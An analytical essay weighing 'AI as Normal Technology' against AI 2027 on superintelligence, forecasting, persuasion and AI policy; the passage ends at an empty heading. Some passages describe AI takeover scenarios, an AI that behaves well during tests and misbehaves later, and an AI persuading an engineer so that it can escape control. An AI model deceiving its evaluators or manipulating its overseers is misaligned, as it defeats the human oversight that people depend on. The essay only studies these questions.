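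None of these definitions says how much "greatly" is. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to replace such phrases with a number. They start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and write it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, which can be a person, an animal or a program. An environment μ is anything the agent can act on that returns observations and rewards, such as a coin-guessing game or chess. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. An agent's intelligence is the sum, over all environments in E, of its expected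 total reward multiplied by the environment's weight.

E contains infinitely many environments, so the formula can't weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, halving it for each extra bit of description. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Weighting by simplicity gives higher scores to agents that make the ordinary guess.

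Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. A chess program earns the full reward of 1 in chess, the most complex environment, and 0.1 in each of the others, so it scores about 0.017. An all-rounder that earns 0.6 everywhere scores about 0.094, nearly six times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise argue that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, plays superbly but has very low universal intelligence.

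Legg and Hutter built a single coherent scale for intelligence, on which a theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest score by definition. But the scale doesn't help much in judging whether superintelligence has arrived. The score depends on K, the length of an environment's shortest description, which no program can compute in general. The score can therefore only be approximated, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) sets out one way to do that. The length of a description also depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that the right choice of reference machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any single environment. The score also gives more weight to environments with short descriptions, which are not the ones that matter most to a hospital or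 an army.

### One scale or many

In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object to the common chart that places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a person and a future AI at rising points on one line. They say that intelligence is not well defined, especially across species, and that no single scale can measure it.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) answered this kind of objection before the essay existed. The paper, dated April 1, gives seven mock proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One argues that "human-level largeness" could mean height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height", and that predictions of larger-than-human machines are meaningless because nobody has picked one of the endless possible measures. The AI Futures Project calls the paper its favourite response to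 Narayanan and Kapoor. It adds that people can argue over whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but nobody should argue over whether a jumbo jet is. Similarly, it says, there is no good answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

The parody works because a jumbo jet exceeds a person in height, length, weight and volume, so it is larger however much each measure counts. Likewise, in the Legg–Hutter formula, an agent that does better than another in every environment gets a higher total under any weights. Good's definition requires superiority on every measure, so it doesn't need a single scale.

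Today's AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, so whether it is more intelligent overall depends on how the tasks are weighted. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* considers the view that some human strength will always offset each machine strength, and finds it harder to defend as machines pass people in more fields. But governments would probably have to decide what to do while AI is still uneven. The lack of a single scale of intelligence therefore supports the complaint that superintelligence is a vague concept during that period, but not the charge that it is incoherent. The AI Futures Project concedes that the term is vague in marginal cases, and isn't sure that the two sides differ here in any way that matters, since Narayanan and Kapoor agree that dangerously capable AI is worth discussing.

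### Power and tools

Instead of "intelligence", Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to talk about "power", which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate. In that sense, they write, modern humans are already superintelligent compared with people who had no technology.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes the danger as a chain in which AI becomes more capable, capable AI gains power, and powerful AI escapes control. The paper proposes letting AI become more capable but stopping it from gaining power. People who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt that this is possible, so they try to make sure that a powerful AI would want what people want.

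This moves attention to a different variable without showing that the old one makes no sense. A brilliant strategist in a prison cell has a lot of capability and little power, and both concepts still make sense. It also leaves open how capability turns into power. A prisoner who can talk the guards into opening the door doesn't need anyone to grant him power. Much therefore depends on persuasion, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI will be much easier to control "if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern".

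Their argument about tools comes closest to a case that superintelligence is incoherent. Since they count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability, better AI also raises human ability. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI could be more intelligent than people using AI. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described a race between people with AI and AI acting alone, and hoped for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI.

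Garfinkel and colleagues parody this too. They argue in jest that human size has no limit, because people can stand on chairs or on one another's shoulders, and that no machine can ever be larger than the same machine with a person added. The second claim is true, and its AI version is nearly as certain. A person with an AI should do at least as well as the AI alone, because the person can always copy the AI's answer. But that would hold even if the person contributed nothing.

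What matters is the size of the contribution:

C = P(person with AI) − P(AI alone),

where P is performance on some task. In chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor say themselves, C is close to zero, because the person can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Where speed counts, waiting for the person can make C negative. Their claim has content only if it means that C will stay well above zero in most work that matters. They think it will, because few tasks need superhuman speed, and for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build narrow automatic tools and keep charge of the whole.

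The tools argument therefore makes superintelligence impossible by definition if "humans" always includes humans who have the same AI. But superintelligence is coherent, and not obviously impossible, if the comparison is with unaided people or with people who have the tools of 2020. Once the two sides state which comparison they mean, they can measure C.

### Tasks that nobody can do much better

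Some outcomes depend partly on chance, so predictions of them contain error that no amount of intelligence can remove, which statisticians call *irreducible error*. In the keynote, Narayanan gave the example of the weather a year from now, which no forecaster can predict because weather is chaotic. He thinks a surprising number of tasks are similar and that people already perform close to the limit.

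The size of the limit follows from the scoring rule that forecasters use. The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the real chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Nobody can reduce the first part. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, a president has a 70 percent chance of re-election. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent and has an expected score of 0.21. A forecaster who says 60 percent has an expected score of 0.22, so they could improve by at most 0.01.

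The 70 percent depends on what people know. With good polls in every district, the chance might turn out to be 90 percent, and the floor would fall to 0.09. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in their guide, writing that irreducible error is not fixed and that better data and training will lower it for both people and AI.

The AI Futures Project also accepts that such limits exist, but sees no reason to expect one at the human level. Someone in 1980 would have taken the best pundits as the limit of forecasting ability. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified *superforecasters*, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, who beat the pundits. Later, teams and weighted crowds did better still. The group adds that evolution on the African savanna did not select for the best possible Brier score, a measure of forecasting accuracy.

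Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the limit they describe comes from the kind of task, not from human biology. Chess rewards enormous amounts of calculation, so a fast machine can far outperform people. Forecasting, they think, needs little calculation, and a trained team with simple tools can get almost all the accuracy the data allow. This argument is better than simply asserting that humans are near the limit, because it gives a reason for the limit and could be shown to be wrong. It supports the word "impossible" for large margins over people in particular tasks. It also creates a small difficulty for Bostrom's definition, since nothing can play noughts and crosses much better than a competent adult. Whether superintelligence is possible in "virtually all domains of interest" then depends on how many domains leave little room to outperform people, which has to be checked for each domain.

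### Surroundings, and four separate dimensions

Rabbits are invasive in Australia and native in Spain, so examining a rabbit in a laboratory will not show whether it is invasive. The same can be said of AGI, defined as AI that can do all economically valuable work. Whether a given model can do a doctor's job depends on whether it can read the records, whether the law lets it prescribe and whether anyone has written down what the doctors know. Narayanan and Kapoor place many of the limits on AI outside the AI system, so on this definition AGI is a property of a system and its surroundings together.

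AGI in this sense is still a coherent concept, just as "invasive species" is, and ecologists predict invasions quite well. But no test inside a company can show that AGI of this kind has arrived, so a government that plans around a company's announcement is planning around the wrong event. The objection doesn't apply to Good's and Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence, because they concern cognitive performance. An AI that could design a cure but wasn't allowed to test it would still meet them.

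Narayanan's keynote generalizes this by separating four things that people tend to treat as one: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence. He claims that "none of these dimensions implies any of the others". He compares the AI community to explorers on the way to Hawaii. From far away, one name for the islands is enough, but close to shore the crew needs a name for each island to know where it is.

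He thinks a limited form of self-improvement could arrive soon. An AI might try thousands of small changes to its own design and keep the ones that work, as older automatic tuning programs did. That might make it faster and cheaper, since speed and cost are easy to check, but not necessarily creative, since no one knows how to test creativity. He thinks economically transformative AI is already here, because today's models could change the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved again.

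The four concepts are separate, as Narayanan says, but *AI 2027* only needs self-improvement to make superintelligence likely and quick, not to imply it. Narayanan thinks the link is weak because of the limits already described, and because new medical treatments need trials that often take 10 to 15 years. By his own division, though, trials limit how fast AI can transform medicine and are not evidence about how well it thinks. His other main reason is that language models seemed nowhere near the great flashes of insight in the history of science. The mathematical proofs AI has produced since July make that judgment harder to hold.

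Separating the four terms turns the disagreement into a *conditional forecast*, a probability estimated on the assumption that some other event has happened. If a company's AI builds its own successor without human help, how likely is it that some AI will beat the best people at nearly every cognitive task within two years? Both camps can answer that question, so the four-dimension argument does more to make the dispute measurable than to show that superintelligence is incoherent.

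### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor based two predictions on their view of human ability. One is that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Alexander called the prediction "a great test case" and admitted that he had found no decisive reply to it.

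Metaculus runs the most direct test. People build AI forecasting bots that compete on several hundred questions, and a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answers about a third of them. The bots can't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the other questions, combines their forecasts, usually by taking the median, and compares the result with the Pros' combined forecast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) gives the scores for every season. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

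| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The score compares, on a logarithmic scale, the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the actual outcome 41 percent when the Pros gave it 50. At −0.26, the two probabilities are almost identical. The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 93 times in 100.

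In the summer, four of the ten Pros each still beat every individual bot, although Metaculus (2026) reported that nine of ten did so in the spring. The choice of bots also matters a great deal, because a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

A second test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One of them, by Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets.

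This result is weaker than the Metaculus one. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams. *Not So Fast* also points out that the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, and a model that copies those prices will appear as accurate as the market.

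Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether any of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 11 beat the market price. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median didn't beat it either. These results fit both the idea that everyone is close to the irreducible error and the idea that most AI systems follow the market.

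Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows three bots in the top five of the summer cup on August 20, including one in first place. De Neufville works with a company that builds forecasting bots, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

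By December 2026, AI had matched trained humans but not meaningfully outperformed them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction holds as worded. The tests don't isolate geopolitics, the area they named, because the questions also cover company results, sport and science. The result is also weak evidence that human forecasters are near a ceiling, because AI should score near zero in 2026 whether or not they are. The disagreement is over whether AI will keep improving after it reaches the human level, and the improvement from −1.25 to −0.26 is too small to distinguish the two accounts (p = 0.784). Alexander expects a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

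Even then, the two sides will need to agree on what "meaningfully" means. Close to a ceiling, the best possible forecaster would beat the Pros by very little on each question. Small edges can still add up over thousands of bets, as they do for a casino. Alexander met the founder of a forecasting company who said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If that is true, the AI need not have been more accurate than the best people. Alexander thinks part of the explanation is that an AI can search for mispriced bets across hundreds of markets a week, while a person would need hours for each. In Bostrom's terms that is an advantage of speed, which a measure of accuracy alone would not capture.

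### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The best evidence comes from two sets of experiments in Britain.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something neutral. To help the human persuaders, the researchers paid bonuses, offered the skilled groups prizes of up to £1,000, and let the debaters choose the issues.

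| Human persuaders | Who they were | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best from a tournament of 1,154 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after about eight hours with the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |
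| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

The AI normally answered in under a second with about 294 words. When the researchers then made it take about a minute and a half and write about as much as a debater, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. The number of claims predicted how much people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were accurate.

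This bears directly on the argument about tools. Narayanan and Kapoor said that limits on human speed are irrelevant in most areas, and they listed limited patience as a minor human weakness that might need some allowance. But in written persuasion, AI's whole measured advantage over the best humans came from speed. However, the experiment compared AI with coached people, not with people who could use the AI while they argued, so it does not measure C.

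In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for it increased donations by 6.6 percent of the bonus, and the AI increased them by 21.3 percent of it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of 14,779 British adults, found that conversations with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

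The changes mostly faded. When the researchers asked people again five to ten months after the debate experiments, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months.

AI has therefore beaten trained humans at persuasion by text, a stronger result than Narayanan and Kapoor's general view of human limits would suggest. Their specific prediction is still open, because nobody in these experiments seriously acted against their own interest. They had already said in the Knight Institute essay that a test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity proved little, since people often give to charity voluntarily. Donating part of £1 is a weaker test of the same kind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*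 (2026) notes other gaps in the research up to March, which mostly concerned public policy and people in Britain and the United States and did not count how often models used manipulative techniques.

Better experiments would help, but they would need to define what counts as acting against one's own interest. Someone who sends their savings to a fraudster usually believes they are making a good investment. If the person's own belief at the time decides what is in their interest, hardly anyone ever acts against it, and the prediction can't fail. If an outsider decides, fraud counts, and researchers can compare AI with experienced con artists, within the limits an ethics committee would allow. They could, for example, use a game with real money in which the adviser gains when the player loses. The average results would still be of little help in judging the case that worries the fast-takeover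 camp, in which an AI needs to persuade one engineer, once, and has weeks to prepare.

### What is left to definition

The conceptual part of the dispute comes down to a few choices that each side can state: which tasks count, how much better "greatly" means, whether the humans have AI, and whose judgment of self-interest applies. Once someone makes these choices, no argument in this debate shows that superintelligence is incoherent. The choice that most weakens the idea is to always count the AI as part of the human team. By definition, the AI then cannot outperform the team, but this doesn't show whether the human is still useful.

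C is the measurable part, and forecasting would be a good place to start. Metaculus already has a team of Pros and a team of bots. A third team, Pros who see the bots' forecasts before giving their own, would show what people add. If that team kept beating the bots as the models improved, Narayanan and Kapoor would have strong evidence for a lasting human contribution, at least in forecasting. If its lead shrank to nothing, as it has in chess, the Pros could match the bots only by copying their forecasts. No tournament can show whether companies and governments will keep people involved once they no longer improve the results. Narayanan thinks that "we can ensure" that people with AI stay ahead of AI acting alone, and he expects this to take policy, politics and hard work.

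## Where prediction and prescription are mixed

When Narayanan says that people "can ensure" they stay ahead of AI acting alone, he is both forecasting and giving advice. He and Kapoor openly present the title of their Knight Institute essay as a description, a prediction and a prescription. Someone could accept one of these and doubt another. A hospital manager might agree that today's AI is a tool, doubt that it will still be one in 2040, and want hospitals to treat it as a tool for as long as they can.

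Prediction and prescription are hardest to separate on the question of control. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool "that we can and should remain in control of". They expect people to keep control partly because they expect companies and governments to insist on it, and they urge both to do so. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction". Narayanan told the audience of *What will be left for us to work on?* that the future he had described was "not guaranteed", but that he wanted to work towards it. Similarly, a doctor might tell a patient that he will walk again in six months partly to encourage him to do the exercises his recovery depends on.

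### What the AI 2027 authors say they are doing

Kokotajlo and colleagues deny mixing prediction and prescription. They introduce *AI 2027* as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and say their goal is predictive accuracy. In a footnote, they write that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of making the prediction come true, but that they "emphatically are not doing this" and hope the events in their story never happen.

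But they want to influence those events. In the preface to the PDF edition of *AI 2027*, they warn that if superintelligence is close, "society is nowhere near prepared", and they hope to start a conversation about how to steer towards a better outcome. A forecast can be both accurate and a warning, as when a sailor calls out that the ship is heading for rocks. Still, they are in the odd position of trying to forecast accurately while hoping to be wrong.

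Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors keep forecast and advice in separate documents. They wrote the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* as the most likely way for people to stay in charge from the same starting point as the race ending. They think slowing down was better than racing, but they don't endorse many of the choices in the slowdown ending. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a sympathetic reviewer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, goes further and calls that ending "an exercise in hope". Kokotajlo's team gave its advice in 2026, in a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, in Astral Codex Ten, presents the plan as a wish list and a road map and says it "isn't another prediction". Lawfare, which interviewed Kokotajlo about the plan, describes the plan's method as "scenario scrutiny", which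 means testing a policy by writing out in detail how it might work in practice.

Putting the forecast and the recommendations in separate documents doesn't make the forecast neutral. In an online exchange, *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a reader cited the footnote and the fact that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety. The critic answered that someone who leaves a company over safety probably still shares most of its view of which safety concerns are legitimate. That is a fair point about the forecasters' choice of topics and their assumptions, but it isn't evidence that their dates are wrong.

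### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast about people, unlike one about the weather, can change the outcome it predicts. If a newspaper predicts that a sound bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, which makes the forecast *self-fulfilling*. If a traffic service predicts a jam on the coast road, drivers may go inland and prevent it, which makes the forecast *self-defeating*. Narayanan and Kapoor would like their forecast to be self-fulfilling, while Kokotajlo and his coauthors would like AI 2027 to be self-defeating.

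A forecast could help prevent what it predicts or help bring it about. Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so its warning has reached at least one person who could act on it. Narayanan used his keynote to advise AI researchers on their careers. He said people who think AI will soon replace them may try to build wealth before their skills lose their value, while people who think AI will amplify them should build skills now. If he is right that skills keep people ahead, acting on either belief helps make it true.

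Narayanan and Kapoor also think the policies people adopt out of fear of superintelligence could bring it closer. Suppose a government lets only a few companies build powerful models. To keep the models safe, the companies train them to decide for themselves which requests are dangerous, and give them users' search histories and other private data to help them judge. The models then have more autonomy and access, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor think AI would gain power. Someone could check this causal claim by comparing how much access tightly restricted models get with how much open ones do.

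This makes it hard to tell later which view was right. Suppose the fast-takeover view implies a 50 percent chance of AI takeover by 2035 if governments do nothing and a 10 percent chance if they act, while the normal-technology view implies almost no chance in either case. Suppose also that someone starts with even odds between the two views, and no takeover has happened by 2035. If governments did nothing, that person's confidence in the fast-takeover view should fall from 50 percent to 33. If governments acted, it should fall only to 47, because a takeover was then unlikely under both views.

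The normal-technology camp could excuse a failed forecast in a similar way. If people lose control of AI, Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that governments ignored their advice. To judge either camp fairly, we would need to know what people did as well as how things turned out. Forecasters could help by stating what they expect under each response. AI 2027 comes close to doing this, since its two endings branch at the committee's vote. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe the branch in which people keep control. Some forecasts, such as how quickly models would learn to write code, avoid the problem because neither text is likely to have had much effect on the outcome.

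### Speculative risks

Governments have to decide what to do about AI takeover before anyone knows whether it can happen. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could establish whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2 percent. It was already on a path that would either hit or miss, so the 2 percent reflected only what astronomers did not know, and further measurements settled the matter. An estimate that nuclear war has a 10 percent chance of happening in the next decade mostly reflects events that have yet to happen, so measurement can't settle it.

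Narayanan and Kapoor put in this category *catastrophic misalignment*, in which an advanced AI does enormous harm by acting against its makers' or users' intentions. They think the true risk may be zero because organisations try systems out on small jobs first. A robot that was told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and stole them would never get a more important job. This is a good answer to fears about a clumsy AI, but it works less well against an AI that behaves during tests and misbehaves later, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine the inside of the system and use other AI to detect it.

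The AI Futures Project uses the example of nuclear war to argue against this distinction, as it did against Narayanan and Kapoor's standard for probabilities. Someone who knew the future would put the chance of nuclear war or of an AI catastrophe at either 0 or 100 percent. Facts unknown today could settle either question, such as whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AIs will behave like agents. A forecaster might start from one nuclear conflict in the past 80 years, but nobody sensible would keep that figure if Vladimir Putin announced on live television that he was starting a nuclear war. The group accepts that AI is the harder case but thinks the difference is one of degree.

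It also accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of applying their standard unevenly, because they warn that AI may erode social trust even though nobody has a precise model of that either.

Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds even without a sharp line. Astronomers kept measuring YR4 because measuring was cheap and the possible impact in 2032 was years away. If a risk is speculative, that is a reason to learn more before paying for expensive protection, provided there is time. Narayanan and Kapoor do make reducing uncertainty a central goal of policy, through research funding and monitoring of how people use AI. The AI Futures Project reads them as telling governments not to focus on speculative risks, but acknowledges that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly say so. Whether there is time to learn more first is an estimate, and the two camps estimate it very differently.

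The AI Futures Project uses COVID-19 to show the harm that waiting can do. Cowen granted that the "base-raters" in his column often do better than experts. But in early 2020, some people said there was "no evidence" of a coming pandemic because the forecast relied on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as well in other countries as in China. The group objects that these people were very uncertain but acted as though they were sure they were safe. It thinks governments should have acted on their best guess.

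This is a convincing argument against demanding proof, but a weaker parallel with AI. In March 2020 anyone could count the infected and see the number doubling, and it was well understood how more cases would lead to more deaths. Measures of AI capability are also rising, but nobody has a similar measure of how capability would lead to takeover.

### The probability at which the best policy changes

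People who use probabilities for such decisions multiply the loss from each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a government must choose between two policies. One is the *resilience* that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, which means preparing to withstand many kinds of shocks. The other is a set of drastic limits like those Kokotajlo described to Rodriguez and Cox, such as keeping track of chips, letting companies use only perhaps 20 percent of their computing power for research, and asking China to match the rules. The losses below are invented and in arbitrary units.

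| Policy | Cost if AI is normal | Cost if AI would escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 0 | 1,000 |
| Drastic limits | 40 | 240 |

The limits waste 40 if AI is normal, through lost benefits and concentrated power. If AI would otherwise escape control, they prevent most of the damage. Let p be the probability that it would. The expected cost of resilience is 1,000p, and the expected cost of the limits is

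40(1 − p) + 240p = 40 + 200p.

Resilience and the limits cost the same when p is 5 percent. At 2 percent, resilience costs 20 and the limits cost 44, so resilience is better. At 10 percent, resilience costs 100 and the limits cost 60, so the limits are better.

The 5 percent threshold depends on the size of the losses. If the limits cause a loss of 240 in a normal world, because they hand the AI market to two or three companies, the threshold rises to 24 percent. If the loss in a normal world stays at 40, but someone counts all the future people whom extinction would prevent from living and puts that loss at 100,000, the threshold falls to about 1 in 1,900, assuming the limits prevent the same share of the damage. So two people can agree on p and on how well the limits work, and still choose different policies because they value the future differently.

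Narayanan and Kapoor's choice of resilience doesn't necessarily mean that their p is low, perhaps 1 percent. They reject this kind of calculation because they think that the probabilities lack foundations and that even the direction of some of the costs is uncertain. If reasonable estimates of p run from 0.5 to 50 percent, the table could support either policy. The closest they come to giving a probability is calling their future the "median outcome". A median leaves up to a 50 percent chance that AI will go further and faster than they expect, so it doesn't show whether their p is above or below 5 percent.

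They also use a different kind of rule: the state should not restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They saw this rule at work in the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill. In their experience, many scholars opposed the bill because they did not share its premises and thought the government was overstepping its authority, though some other opponents were companies protecting their interests. The rule resembles the one for juries. A juror who thinks the accused is 70 percent likely to be guilty should vote to acquit, and her vote does not mean she thinks him innocent. Under a rule like this, the decision depends on whether the evidence would convince people who did not already share the fear, not on whether p passes 5 percent.

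The AI Futures Project also doubts that Narayanan and Kapoor consistently apply the rule against limiting freedom on the basis of contested beliefs. The two writers want to prevent AI from entrenching bias and discrimination, and laws to prevent this limit freedom on that basis too.

Rejecting probabilities is not enough to justify resilience. Someone who refuses to guess p and only wants to avoid the worst outcome would choose the drastic limits, since 240 is less than 1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor would fill in the table differently. They think governments cannot keep powerful AI in a few hands, because the knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, and that trying would make AI risks worse in the long run. If so, the 240 should be 1,000 or more, and resilience is better at every value of p. A good part of the policy dispute is therefore about whether drastic limits would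 work, and evidence can help answer that even for people who will never agree on p.

### Resilience as a policy

Narayanan and Kapoor take the idea of resilience from Marchant and Stevens, who define it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a system without it is computing in the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that a single worm could spread through all of them. They fear the same if most products depend on one or two AI models. They would counter AI-written scam emails by improving spam filters and training staff, and bioweapons by strengthening controls on dangerous materials, which work whether or not the attacker used AI.

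Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals by whether they depend on the forecast. Most are "no regret" policies, such as early warning systems and more technical expertise in government, which help whatever AI turns out to be. The AI Futures Project supports many of them. A smaller group, which includes open models, more competition and several regulators instead of one, would help if AI is normal technology, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these policies might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

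The AI Futures Project thinks the wider spread of AI would make governments slower to react. It compares this to tightening sanctions on terrorist groups after an attack, which would be easier for a government dealing with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The comparison fits threats that the state has to shut down quickly, but it fits less well when the threat is a flaw in the banks' own software, because having many different systems limits the damage.

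Narayanan and Kapoor expected a sharper conflict of values over power. They wrote that defending against superintelligence requires concentrating power, while they want to spread it. But the AI Futures Project denies wanting to ban open models while leaving the companies alone, and its 2026 proposal would spread power across more companies and countries, Axios reports. The two sides now want something similar on concentration of power, though the proposal would still slow research for years, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider drastic.

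### Critics of the word "normal"

Some critics find advice even in the title. Watters treats "normal" as a rhetorical choice and asks what has changed since Narayanan and Kapoor called some AI "snake oil" in their book. Either AI now works as advertised, which Watters denies, or society has grown used to the false claims. Watters also thinks the word implies that technology always moves towards "progress", and cites the historian David Noble in response. Noble argued in *Forces of Production* that corporate and military interests shaped the automation of American factories. Watters wants people to ask who has power over AI before they ask whether it is normal.

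Part of this criticism is mistaken. Watters takes "normal" to mean mundane, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny, and they are as firm as Watters in rejecting the idea that technology determines the future. But Watters has a point about which choices they leave open. In the guide they write that "AI is not going away", and in the Knight Institute essay they ask governments to help it spread. They offer people many ways to adapt to AI but little room to refuse it, so a teacher who wants to keep AI out of her classroom will get no practical help from them in doing that.

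The word "normal" can also be purely descriptive. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from the newsletter How to Think About Technology, Lee Vinsel tells a group of historians how people usually take up new tools. Early adopters show what is possible, others try the tools, and most people wait until the usefulness is obvious. Vinsel finds that people have taken up generative AI this way so far, and calls it boring. Better adoption data could show that Vinsel is wrong, and someone could accept the whole account and still think schools should keep AI out. Calling AI "normal" is prescriptive only when it also means that people should treat AI as they treated earlier technologies.

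### How far the two can be separated

Narayanan's forecast that people will keep control of AI contains three claims: that they could do so at a reasonable cost, that they will choose to, and that they ought to. The first is a question for engineers and economists. The second is a political forecast. His own advocacy may change the outcome, but people also forecast elections while candidates are campaigning. Only the third is a question of values. Each claim can be judged separately, so someone could find that he is right about the first and too hopeful about the second.

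Readers have reason to be careful with each side's estimates, though possible bias doesn't show that any estimate is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor predict roughly what they want, so wishful thinking could make their forecast too calm. AI 2027 predicts an outcome its writers dread, which rules out ordinary wishful thinking, but a warning gets more attention when the danger is near, so the forecast could be too alarming.

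Even if both sides agreed on every number, they would still differ in values. Narayanan said in the keynote that people often imagine AI systems owning and running companies, and worry about what would happen if those systems were misaligned. He thinks a world in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people is already a catastrophe for human dignity and democratic government, even if the AI is aligned. He would want to forbid such companies even if better alignment research resolved the usual worry about them.

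## The 2025 joint statement: what both sides agreed, by date and capability level

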